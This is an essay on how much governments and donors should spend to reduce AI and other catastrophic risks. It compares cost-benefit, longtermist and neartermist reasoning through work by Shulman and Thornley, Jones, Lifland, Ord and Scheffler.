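Someone who won't donate $1,000 to make herself slightly safer may still be glad to pay it in tax if everyone else pays too. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley ask how much such a tax should raise. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules.

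The method depends on the value of a statistical life. If people will pay $700 each on average to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer these amounts from surveys, from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, and from spending on bike helmets and smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

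Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. These combine to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

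They then propose a package of measures against all three dangers. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it.
2. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
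3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the benefit comes only at the end of the decade. At 7% a year, the highest discount rate they found in federal guidance, the benefit shrinks to $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test because its benefit of $646 billion exceeds its cost of $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Unlike the case for longtermism, this result holds even under a person-affecting view combined with a steep discount rate. The calculation also excludes benefits to people outside the United States.

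Only about 3% of the money is for AI, though. About $300 billion of the itemised $319.6 billion is for pandemic measures, including more than $120 billion for a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for nuclear risks and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They also argue that the pandemic measures would be worth the money just for making another Covid-19 less likely. A reader could accept the whole package without being convinced that AI is dangerous.

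The AI portion is easier to justify than the whole package because it costs only $10 billion. Under the same valuation, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade, so the work would have to remove only about 0.15% of that risk.

The 0.1 percentage point figure is a guess. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar" and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The cautious version has a much smaller margin, and fails if the package reduces the risk by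 less than about 0.06 points.

### The overshoot objection

Another reason Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations is that they think the longtermist argument "overshoots". If a government based its policy on the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, even a minuscule reduction in existential risk would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. The government could pay researchers large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies. It could keep trained colonists permanently underground, ready to rebuild civilisation. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut things that do little for humanity's survival, such as Social Security, many kinds of medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people of new cures.

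Most voters would not put up with this, so no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay and seldom requires much more of them than is in their own interest. The objection is to longtermism as a basis for government policy, and a longtermist could accept it in full and still believe that the premise is true.

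Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis, since it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would. The best measures, including AI safety work, already pass a cost-benefit test, and further measures achieve less once those are in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1%. Safer research practices that halve the chance of an outbreak reduce that risk by half a percentage point if they come first. If a monitoring network has already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same practices reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

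They use illustrative numbers here and don't estimate how much risk would remain under either policy. Even the small difference implied by "almost as much" could matter a great deal to longtermists. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, reducing the risk by a further 0.01 percentage points is worth ten billion of them.

Longtermism still has some role in Shulman and Thornley's scheme. Citizens may be willing to pay for things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges for survivors. If they paid an average of $5 a year each, the United States could spend $1.65 billion annually on them. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists may try to raise that sum by persuading people, but should not press the government, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. They also think longtermists are well suited to lobbying for the basic package. Many people would benefit from a safer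 world, but few have a self-interested reason to work for one, because whoever does the work bears a large share of the burden and gets a small share of the benefit.

### Jones's model

Calculations that count only living people can also justify very large budgets for reducing AI risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones, a Stanford economist, doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. But if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is around 5% of GDP a year.

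This sum gives the value of removing the whole risk, without asking whether money can remove it. To include that, Jones imagines a typical person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either goes extinct, with probability δ(x), or survives. If it survives, she gets the rest of her life, which has a value of V, discounted by a factor β because it comes later. She should increase x until

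u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the well-being she loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how much that dollar lowers her chance of dying, multiplied by the value of the life she would keep. As long as the right side is larger, she should spend more. Jones rewrites the condition in terms of s, the share of income spent on reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = η · δ · v

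Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of her remaining life measured in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. Using low values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, Jones gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's full model specifies how the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1% with no spending, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, bringing it down to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. With US GDP at about $31 trillion, this spending would be nearly $5 trillion a year. The table shows how the results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

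| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Extinction risk left, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, instead of 50% | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
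| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

In the last row, Jones adds a future generation as large as the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average living American. This nearly doubles the best level of spending. When spending is more effective, the best budget can be smaller, as in the sixth row, because less money is then needed.

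Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs. In 33.1% of runs, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When the model also counted one future generation, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 15.0%, so in roughly 18% of runs spending was justified only if that generation counted.

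These figures come from a March 2025 draft. Jones's slides from that August contain the same simulation results. The published chapter's abstract keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

### A problem with the units

The baseline result conflicts with the value Jones places on a life. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and he assumes that spending all of it would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At his value of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The recommended policy costs about $134,000 per person over the decade, for a reduction worth about $33,000.

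The draft seems to mix units of time. It measures the value of a life in *years* of consumption but treats the income of the whole ten-year period as if it were a single year's, which makes the spending look like a tenth of its actual cost. If the equation includes all ten years of costs, the best spending in the baseline is zero. The figure of 15.8% of GDP then applies to a risk of 10%, and a risk of 5% would justify about 8%. The best spending would also be zero in most of the simulated runs, which have risks of at most 2%.

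In the corrected baseline, people who care only about the living would spend nothing, while adding Jones's one future generation would raise the best level of spending to about 5% of GDP. On these assumptions, the case for spending anything depends on counting that future generation. At Hubinger's 10%, concern for living people is enough to justify spending.

Jones's more modest claims hold up better. In an interview with Dave Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and in his slides he describes $100 billion a year as easy to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion. At $10 million per American life, spending that much would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, which would cut a 1% risk by 3%. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also conclude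 from an economic model that a typical person would devote massive resources to AI safety and, in some cases, would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI at all.

### How much risk the money removes

The value of a life is the input to these calculations with the most evidence behind it. Jones's 1% risk is a guess, though a cautious one compared with the survey of AI researchers he cites, in which the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. He offers no evidence for how much of the risk money can remove, or how fast, and his simulations cover almost the full range from none of the risk to all of it.

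Even in the draft's own terms, a small change to these guesses can eliminate the budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, the best budget is 7.2% of GDP a year, but if it would remove less than about 15%, the best budget is zero.

Researchers who agree that AI is dangerous can differ widely on how much of the risk spending would remove. Jones's baseline implies that the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assumed 1%, roughly 900 times as much. If Greaves and MacAskill are right about the first billion, and further spending follows the same kind of curve as in Jones's model, then even with the costs corrected it would be worth spending somewhat under $300 billion over the decade to protect living Americans from a 1% risk. That is only about 0.1% of GDP a year, but it is far more than the world was spending on AI risk when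 Shulman and Thornley wrote, which they estimated at under $100 million a year.

The first few billion spent probably achieve much more than later billions, since there must be some cheap and useful work to do before anyone has to spend a tenth of the economy. Jones's curve doesn't allow for this, because each further sum of the same size removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk. The runs in which he recommends spending nothing are therefore only weak evidence against a small programme, and those in which he recommends spending 20% of GDP are only weak evidence for a huge one.

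The money could also make matters worse. Jones's model includes the possibility that spending has no effect, but not that it does harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten), a forum post about Jones's paper, asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed per dollar, and added that many people trying to reduce AI risk accuse many others in the field of increasing it.

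In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts that one can separate safety spending from spending on AI itself, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. He also suspects that surveys of AI researchers are biased. But he praises Jones for taking on an important problem despite the lack of data.

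### Whether extinction is as bad as eight billion deaths

Both calculations treat a catastrophe as a very large number of separate deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, questions whether societies value their survival this way. She looks at government spending on asteroids, which can also threaten everyone at once. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion on a programme that lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

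In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, so the public wasn't against the spending. She suggests that spending may be low because people find it hard to judge very small probabilities, or because they really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. In the first case, the low spending is a mistake that cost-benefit analysis could correct. But if people really do care less about extinction, it's harder to say that a government following their preferences should spend more.

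She also points out that a country can't keep the benefits of preventing extinction for itself. Other countries might leave the United States to pay for alignment research, or speed up their own AI development if the United States slowed down. But Shulman and Thornley argue that shared benefits also make it worthwhile to share costs. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 points would fail their cautious test for the United States alone, but would be worth the money for a group of countries that split the bill. Few countries had shown much interest by September 2025, when Chevalier observed that the United States had maintained its asteroid spending while cutting its spending on AI risk.

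A government that spends $7 million to save one of its own citizens is also paying far more per life than a donor would, since the donor could give to bednets instead. At Alexander's rate of $30 million for each one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse, that donor would value a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk at about $30 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

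## The view that ranking AI risk first requires counting future people

Some effective altruists agree that AI might kill everyone and that more people should work to prevent it, but they think AI is the best use of the next dollar or career only if future people count. This is a harder test than a government needs to apply, since it can approve a safety programme once the benefits exceed the costs. A donor with a million dollars or a graduate with one career has to compare AI with alternatives such as bednets, because whatever goes to one cannot also go to the other.

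### Worth doing and worth doing first

The claim that reducing AI risk is worthwhile is easy to confuse with the claim that it should come first, because both start from the same facts. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, reducing that chance is worth doing on almost any moral view. Whether it is the *best* thing to do also depends on how much one more dollar would reduce the risk and what that dollar could achieve elsewhere.

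In March 2025, commenters on 80,000 Hours' announcement that it would concentrate on AGI talked past each other about whether a focus on existential risk requires longtermism. One wrote that it seemed to, for an altruist choosing between causes. Another replied "No it doesn't!" and linked to Alexander's essay. The first answered that Alexander was addressing the separate question of how to motivate people. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter wrote that caring about existential risk doesn't require longtermism but making it the top priority probably does, since work against factory farming looks much more cost-effective in the near term and the best global health charities probably do too. Others responded that nobody needs philosophy to fear for their children. One participant downvoted a reply of this kind because it only repeated that preventing extinction is valuable, when the question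 was whether one more dollar would do more good there than elsewhere.

### Lifland's price list

Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested the stronger claim because he found it suspiciously convenient that people should work on existential risk whether or not they care about future generations. He estimated what it costs to save one life in several different ways, counting only people now alive.

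For AI, he used an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk, and assumed that the spending would last 30 years. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimated, that $3 billion saves eight million lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01), or one per $375. He calculated the other costs per life in much the same way.

| Use of the money | Main assumption | Cost per present life |
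|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | Ten times as effective as global health | $450 (equivalent) |
| Pandemics that threaten humanity | 1% of a published cost estimate | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of five billion deaths | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bednets | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 |

AI is the cheapest option on the list, at a twelfth of the cost of bednets. Lifland still called the options approximately equal, because he did not trust differences of 10 or even 100 times in estimates this rough. Dustin Moskovitz, the funder, objected on Twitter that finding these causes "merely 4-20X better" without counting future people was hardly a decisive argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at the foundation Moskovitz funds, agreed, provided the table was right, but thought AI risk was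 much harder to reduce than Lifland had assumed. The two therefore disagreed about tractability, which did not require either to take a view about population ethics.

The table has other weak points. Ord's 10% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and Lifland treats every such catastrophe as killing all eight billion people. If only one in ten killed everyone, saving a life through AI work would cost $3,750. The nuclear row is supposed to use the same tractability as the pandemic row, but it assumes that removing 1% of the risk costs ten times the $2.4 billion that the pandemic row implies. If the nuclear row also used $2.4 billion, preventing nuclear war would cost $120 per life saved and rank first. That would support Lifland's suspicion that a person who ignores future generations might prefer to work on disasters that kill billions but leave survivors.

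A commenter pointed out that the estimates also count too many people. People born later gradually replace those now alive, so a disaster in 2095 would kill few of today's eight billion. The objection matters less for AI than it did in 2022, because many forecasters now expect the danger within a decade or two.

Counting animals could change the ranking. Lifland's $450 figure is based on a source that, according to another commenter, weights chickens by their number of neurons. The commenter thought that if chickens matter roughly as much as their reactions to suffering suggest, improving their lives could be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as reducing existential risk. Extinction would also end factory farming, so preventing extinction looks even worse to anyone who counts farm animals and ignores the future.

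The global health price has far better evidence behind it. GiveWell (2021), the charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Hassenfeld founded, explained its $4,500 figure using a distribution of bednets in Guinea. The money delivers about 1,000 nets, and the 795 that people use protect 1,431 people. About 12 of those people would die each year without nets, and academic studies suggest that nets reduce this to about 11.4. Over the 2.1 years that the nets last, this prevents 1.3 deaths, which GiveWell reduces to one because some other funders will respond by spending their money elsewhere. Researchers can check most of these steps by visiting houses and counting nets. Nobody can check in a similar way the claim that $3 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI. A forum discussion from September 2025, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, found no equivalent ranking for donors to AI safety, though one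 researcher had evaluated some organisations in the field.

### What one percentage point is worth

The same comparison can also show the most a donor should pay to reduce extinction risk. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million of them in expectation. If global health programs can save a life for $5,000, a donor should pay at most about $410 billion for that reduction. Above that price, the money would save more living people if it went to global health.

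People still use $5,000 per life as a round number, as Alexander did in late 2026 in *The One Comment All The Real Effective Altruists Had About "The Altruists"*. The averages in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, range from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for bednets, which would make the percentage point worth between $287 billion and $451 billion. In August 2026, GiveWell gave $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to prevent 67,000 deaths (Lewars, 2026, *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*). At that grant's cost of about $4,100 per life, the break-even price falls to about $340 billion.

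The *next* dollar buys less than the average one. GiveWell scores its grants as multiples of a benchmark, and the Congo grant scored about 16. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered anything that scored at least 8. By August 2026 the bar was 6, according to Lewars. If the cost of saving a life rises in proportion, the last life GiveWell saves costs about $11,000, and the percentage point is worth about $900 billion. (This is rough, because the scores also include benefits other than preventing deaths.)

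Global health donors now have much more money to spend. In July 2026, the foundation Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* forecasts more than $1 billion in grants for 2026, over twice the total for 2025. As that money uses up the cheapest ways of saving lives, AI safety work does not need to be as cost-effective to rank above global health.

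The break-even price also holds only if global health could absorb the money, which it couldn't. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so 82 million lives is more than a century of malaria deaths. The comparison works for a donor with $10 million, but a government with $400 billion to spend would need a different point of comparison.

The percentage point would cost $30 billion at Lifland's rate, which assumes that later spending works as well as earlier spending. On Jones's baseline curve, with a risk of 10%, it would cost about $10 trillion. The break-even price lies between the two, so a donor who counts only living people should choose AI if Lifland's rate is right and bednets if Jones's curve is right.

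Counting future people, at ten billion lives a century for 100 million years, gives a total of 10¹⁶ lives, about 1.2 million times the present population. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then save an expected 10¹⁴ lives. At $5,000 a life, the break-even price rises from $410 billion to $500 quadrillion, which is several thousand years of world output and far more than either estimate of the cost.

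However, a donor could count far fewer than 10¹⁶ lives and still prefer to fund work on AI risk. At $4,100 a life, even Jones's $10 trillion would be worth spending to someone who counted about 240 billion lives, which is roughly the next 2,400 years at ten billion lives a century. So the stronger claim seems to require counting only some future people. A commenter on Lifland's post similarly concluded that existential risk is the top priority if future generations together matter at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. Another commenter had earlier tweeted that he probably wouldn't work on existential risk if the world were going to end in 1,000 years. He said he would feel more confident saying that he probably wouldn't if there would be only about ten times as many beings in the future as there are today.

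The first of these commenters based the multiple of 10 to 100 on diminishing returns. The first percentage point might cost $10 billion, but the next could cost $100 billion or more. If others will spend tens of billions on existential risk over the coming decades, a donor should ask what additional money would achieve. Another commenter had worked on estimates in which AI safety saved present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but those estimates covered only roughly the first $3 billion of spending. Lifland was less sure that AI safety had any easy work to start with, since researchers had not yet agreed on how to approach the problem.

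### One chance in a million

Diminishing returns are also the reason to doubt Alexander's assumption that $30 million could buy much more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse. Lifland replied that $30 million for that chance is equivalent to $3 billion for reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points. His benchmark was a proposed fund that aimed to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for the same reduction. Alexander's price was only three times the upper limit, a difference Lifland thought was well within the likely error. On Jones's curve, with a risk of 10%, one chance in a million would cost about $1 billion.

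The fund's range is weak evidence either way. As a commenter noted, it is what someone was willing to pay for the reduction, and doesn't show that anyone can provide it at that price.

Alexander also argued, correctly, that nobody can reliably calculate probabilities as low as one in a million, but people still need to estimate them. Lifland gave the example of a single day's work by an average AI safety researcher. It must change the risk by less than one in a million, if at all, and someone still has to decide whether to pay for it. Small reductions in extinction risk can also save many lives in expectation. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the programmes it funded in its 2025 financial year should save about 86,000 people. To save as many living people in expectation, AI safety work would have to lower the probability of extinction by about one in 95,000.

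One commenter on Sanjay's post, the neartermist who put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% to 5% over 30 years, applied this reasoning to their own career. Lowering the risk from 2% to 1.9999% would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and the commenter thought they had better ways to do that much good. Doing it through bednets would mean giving about $33 million, which few careers make possible. But the commenter also suspected that safety work speeds AI up, and wanted to serve the poor and animals in particular. They would regard their life as wasted if their work turned out to be useless, and someone with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction will almost certainly not prevent it.

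One in a million may be a reasonable guess for how much a career in AI safety lowers the risk of extinction. The model in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a forum post from 2026, values an extra early-career researcher at a few million dollars a year in donations to GiveWell. Its author endorses the result only as an illustration of what a sceptic's assumptions imply. According to a comment on the post, the model assumes that each doubling of staff lowers the risk by 7%. If 1,000 people already work on a 1% risk of extinction, the next person lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a million, which saves about 8,000 present lives in expectation. If 10,000 people already work on it, the next person saves about 800.

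Other guesses are much higher. A calculation in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* supposes that a median researcher averts 31 "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. That would save about 250,000 present lives in expectation, or about 10³¹ lives if we count 10³⁶ people in the Milky Way. A factor of 31 between guesses can change which career a neartermist should choose, but it would matter little to a longtermist who accepts the larger population.

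### Where the two outlooks fund different things

A second forum post from 2022 makes a different argument, based on Ord's definition of "existential risk", which refers to humanity's long-term potential. The post argues that without some idea of that potential, nobody could say what extinction, lock-in and an irreversible loss of technology have in common. It accepts that preventing extinction makes sense on a neartermist view, but concludes that reducing existential risk in general is inherently longtermist.

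A definition doesn't determine who has a reason to act. A fire is an insured loss only if the owner has a policy, but she has a reason to put it out either way. Similarly, someone who would live under a permanent tyranny has good reason to resist it even if she doesn't care about its permanence. The argument does show that a person who counts only the living has little use for the category. She would rank disasters by how many living people they kill or ruin, and so would make different grants.

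She would probably not fund a refuge, for example. If a $1 billion bunker for 10,000 people were certain to work, and there were a 1% chance of a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone, the bunker would save 100 living people in expectation, at $10 million each. If its occupants would go on to rebuild civilisation and have 10¹⁶ descendants, it would save 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, at a thousandth of a cent each. Lifland later noted that his price for existential risk work in general should be somewhat higher, because the fund's range was influenced by refuges and similar measures, which would not stop most people from dying.

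The refuge is a case of Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. If only living people count, the second war is about 1% worse than the first, so preventing the first is nearly as valuable as preventing the second. If later generations also count, the deaths of the last 1% could account for almost all of the loss. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, used this comparison on Twitter to argue for putting AI ahead of pandemics. He thought the worst engineered pandemic would more likely kill 99.99% of people and leave enough survivors for humanity to recover, while AI would kill everyone.

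Without that argument, pandemics rank higher relative to AI. Better ventilation and faster vaccines also help against ordinary diseases and outbreaks that kill a million people, and a neartermist counts all of those lives. One commenter on Lifland's post thought such benefits justified prioritizing biosecurity and climate change, but was less confident about nuclear war and AI. Another noted that even within biosecurity, measures to prevent a catastrophe can differ from measures to prevent extinction.

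The two outlooks also value safety over different periods. A neartermist, who counts only people now alive, cares almost entirely about the risk over the next 80 years or so, while a longtermist cares most about the risk after that. If humanity survives the present danger and then faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each century, it will last 1,000 centuries on average. Institutions that kept the risk at 0.01% would extend that average to 10,000 centuries and add 9 × 10¹³ lives, assuming ten billion lives a century. A neartermist would have no reason to fund such institutions unless they also made this century safer.

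The two outlooks also differ when the risk is small. At Lifland's rate of $3 billion to remove 1% of whatever risk exists, AI work costs $375 per present life saved if the risk is 10%. If the risk is 1%, which Nanda thought was enough to justify the work, it costs $3,750, just below the $4,100 for the Congo bednet grant. At one in a thousand, it costs $37,500, about nine times as much as bednets. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives lowers that last figure to three cents a life.

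Holden Karnofsky expressed a similar view in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He was convinced that AI risk deserved attention mostly because he thought it was very large and very neglected, and he expected to remain convinced even with modest estimates of how many people it might affect. He was less convinced that people should work on such risks if they were very small, and he had mixed feelings about whether creating a good life is as good as preventing a premature death.

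### Whether people choose causes this way

Alexander replied to Lifland that he couldn't tell which decision the price list was supposed to inform. Ordinary people, he argued, don't compare costs per life, and wouldn't ask for the figures before choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. Effective altruists as a group weren't following the list either, since they spent more on global health, its most expensive item, than on animal welfare and AI combined. A perfect philosopher would have to settle other questions before longtermism, such as whether extinction would be partly good because it would end animal suffering.

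In his original essay, he suggested that people who fund something other than existential risk are usually acting as a "moral parliament". They give each moral view they find plausible a share of the budget, as a parliament gives parties seats, rather than giving it all to the cause they calculate to be best. A donor who does this can fund AI safety without deciding whether it is the top priority.

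This fairly describes how people behave, but it doesn't establish what they should do. Lifland was mainly concerned with honesty towards people making a large commitment. He agreed that society should do more about existential risk, with or without longtermism. But he thought one might need some degree of longtermism to recommend a career in the field strongly and honestly, because it was unclear whether such a career was the best choice for someone who cared only about the present. A recruiter who personally relies on the value of future generations but uses only the short argument leaves out a premise that the recruit might reject.

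The dispute would hardly matter in practice if the risk were high enough and reducing it were cheap enough. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and work on it is ten times less effective than Lifland assumed, it still saves present lives for $3,750 each. *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* applies the same reasoning to delay. At roughly $10,000 per life, GiveWell's charities provide a day of life for about 50 cents. With a 10% chance of extinction and about ten billion people, delaying AGI by one day gives them a billion days of life in expectation, worth around $500 million, so a year's delay would be worth about $180 billion. One participant in the 2025 exchange guessed that campaigning for a pause might cost no more than a few billion dollars for each year gained, though nobody has yet secured a year's delay. If that guess is right, a donor would choose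 the campaign over bednets without considering anyone born after 2100.

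## Moral reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on how many people could live later

Many people think extinction would be uniquely terrible without counting lives, though a donor who compares AI work with bednets has to count them, whether they are the lives of people alive now or of people who might live later. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. A person can care a great deal about that difference without believing the world gets worse each time a happy person fails to be born. So there are positions between fearing for one's own life and accepting strong longtermism.

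### Ord's reasons

Toby Ord set out several such reasons in the second chapter of *The Precipice*. The loss of humanity's long-term future moves him most, but he did not want the case to rest on it alone. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, also titled *The Precipice*, he discussed the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction matters because 10³⁰ people might live later. He had "always found it a bit like a trick", in which no step looks wrong but the conclusion still fails to convince. He therefore offered several justifications, so that a reader who accepts any one of them has a reason to care.

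The most obvious reason to prevent extinction is that in almost any realistic catastrophe, the people alive at the time would have their lives cut short and see everything they cared about ruined. Ord notes that this reason doesn't cover every case, because humanity could in theory end with everyone painlessly disappearing at the end of a natural life.

Ord's second reason concerns the past. About 10,000 generations have handed down tools, knowledge and institutions, and without that inheritance we could not make even a crude iron shovel. Ord borrows the idea of a partnership between the generations from the 18th-century politician Edmund Burke. People cannot give anything back to the dead, but they can pass on what they received. Extinction would prevent that. It would also cut short projects too long for any single generation, such as understanding the universe, and end any chance of making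 amends for past atrocities.

It isn't clear whom this duty is owed to. If it is owed to later generations, someone who thinks unborn people have no claim to exist will reply that extinction leaves nobody to wrong. If it is owed to the dead, it must be possible to wrong people who will never know about it. Many people accept that breaking a promise made to a dying person does this.

Ord also judges humanity's character, as if the whole species were one person. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, so humanity is like an adolescent. Politicians rarely look more than a couple of elections ahead, which on Ord's scale is like a teenager planning only the next eight hours. He calls the qualities humanity lacks, such as prudence and patience, civilisational virtues. This reason requires a long future, though not a populous one. Never thinking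 past this evening is imprudent for a teenager because she probably has sixty years ahead of her, but it wouldn't be imprudent for a patient with a day to live.

The last reason is humanity's possible significance in the universe, an idea Ord credits to Max Tegmark, Martin Rees and Carl Sagan. Earth may be the only place with life, or with intelligent life, or with beings who can tell right from wrong. If so, extinction would remove something that exists nowhere else in the universe. Discovering a civilisation around another star would weaken this reason considerably, but it would not make the death of everyone on Earth any less bad for them.

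### Depending on people who come later

In his two lectures titled *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live out normal lives but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent just because they would be dead by then. He also thinks few would weigh the end of all joy against the end of all torture before deciding whether to be dismayed.

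Scheffler also expects that many of people's current activities would seem less worthwhile. A cancer researcher works towards a cure that may be decades away and would be valuable mainly because it would keep saving patients long afterwards. The same is true of much political activism and many attempts to build institutions or protect the environment. People would probably be less eager to have children. Comfort and pleasure would be affected least, though Scheffler is not sure what would still be comforting.

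People already work on long-term projects knowing that they may die before the work pays off. The work would still have a point if they died, but not if everyone else did. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, other people's survival matters more to us than our own.

The asteroid in Scheffler's first scenario also kills everyone's friends and children, which could explain most of people's dismay. He therefore uses a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but no more babies are born. If people would still lose heart, the cause must be the absence of future people, most of whom they would never have met. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* quotes his view that anyone surprised by this has "overestimated our independence and self-sufficiency".

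This gives someone with a person-affecting view a reason to care about later generations, because people alive now would bear the loss. For a young person, this loss is probably small compared with losing her own life. But an 85-year-old who expects to die within ten years has few years to lose to AI, so most of what she has at stake may be the survival of her grandchildren, her trade or her country.

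Scheffler's reason doesn't depend on having many successors or a very long future. People research cancer even though they know the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. His reason can also apply to losses short of total extinction. He observes that for some people, the survival of their nation or community matters nearly as much as that of their loved ones. The permanent loss of one culture could leave its last members in much the same position as people facing human extinction.

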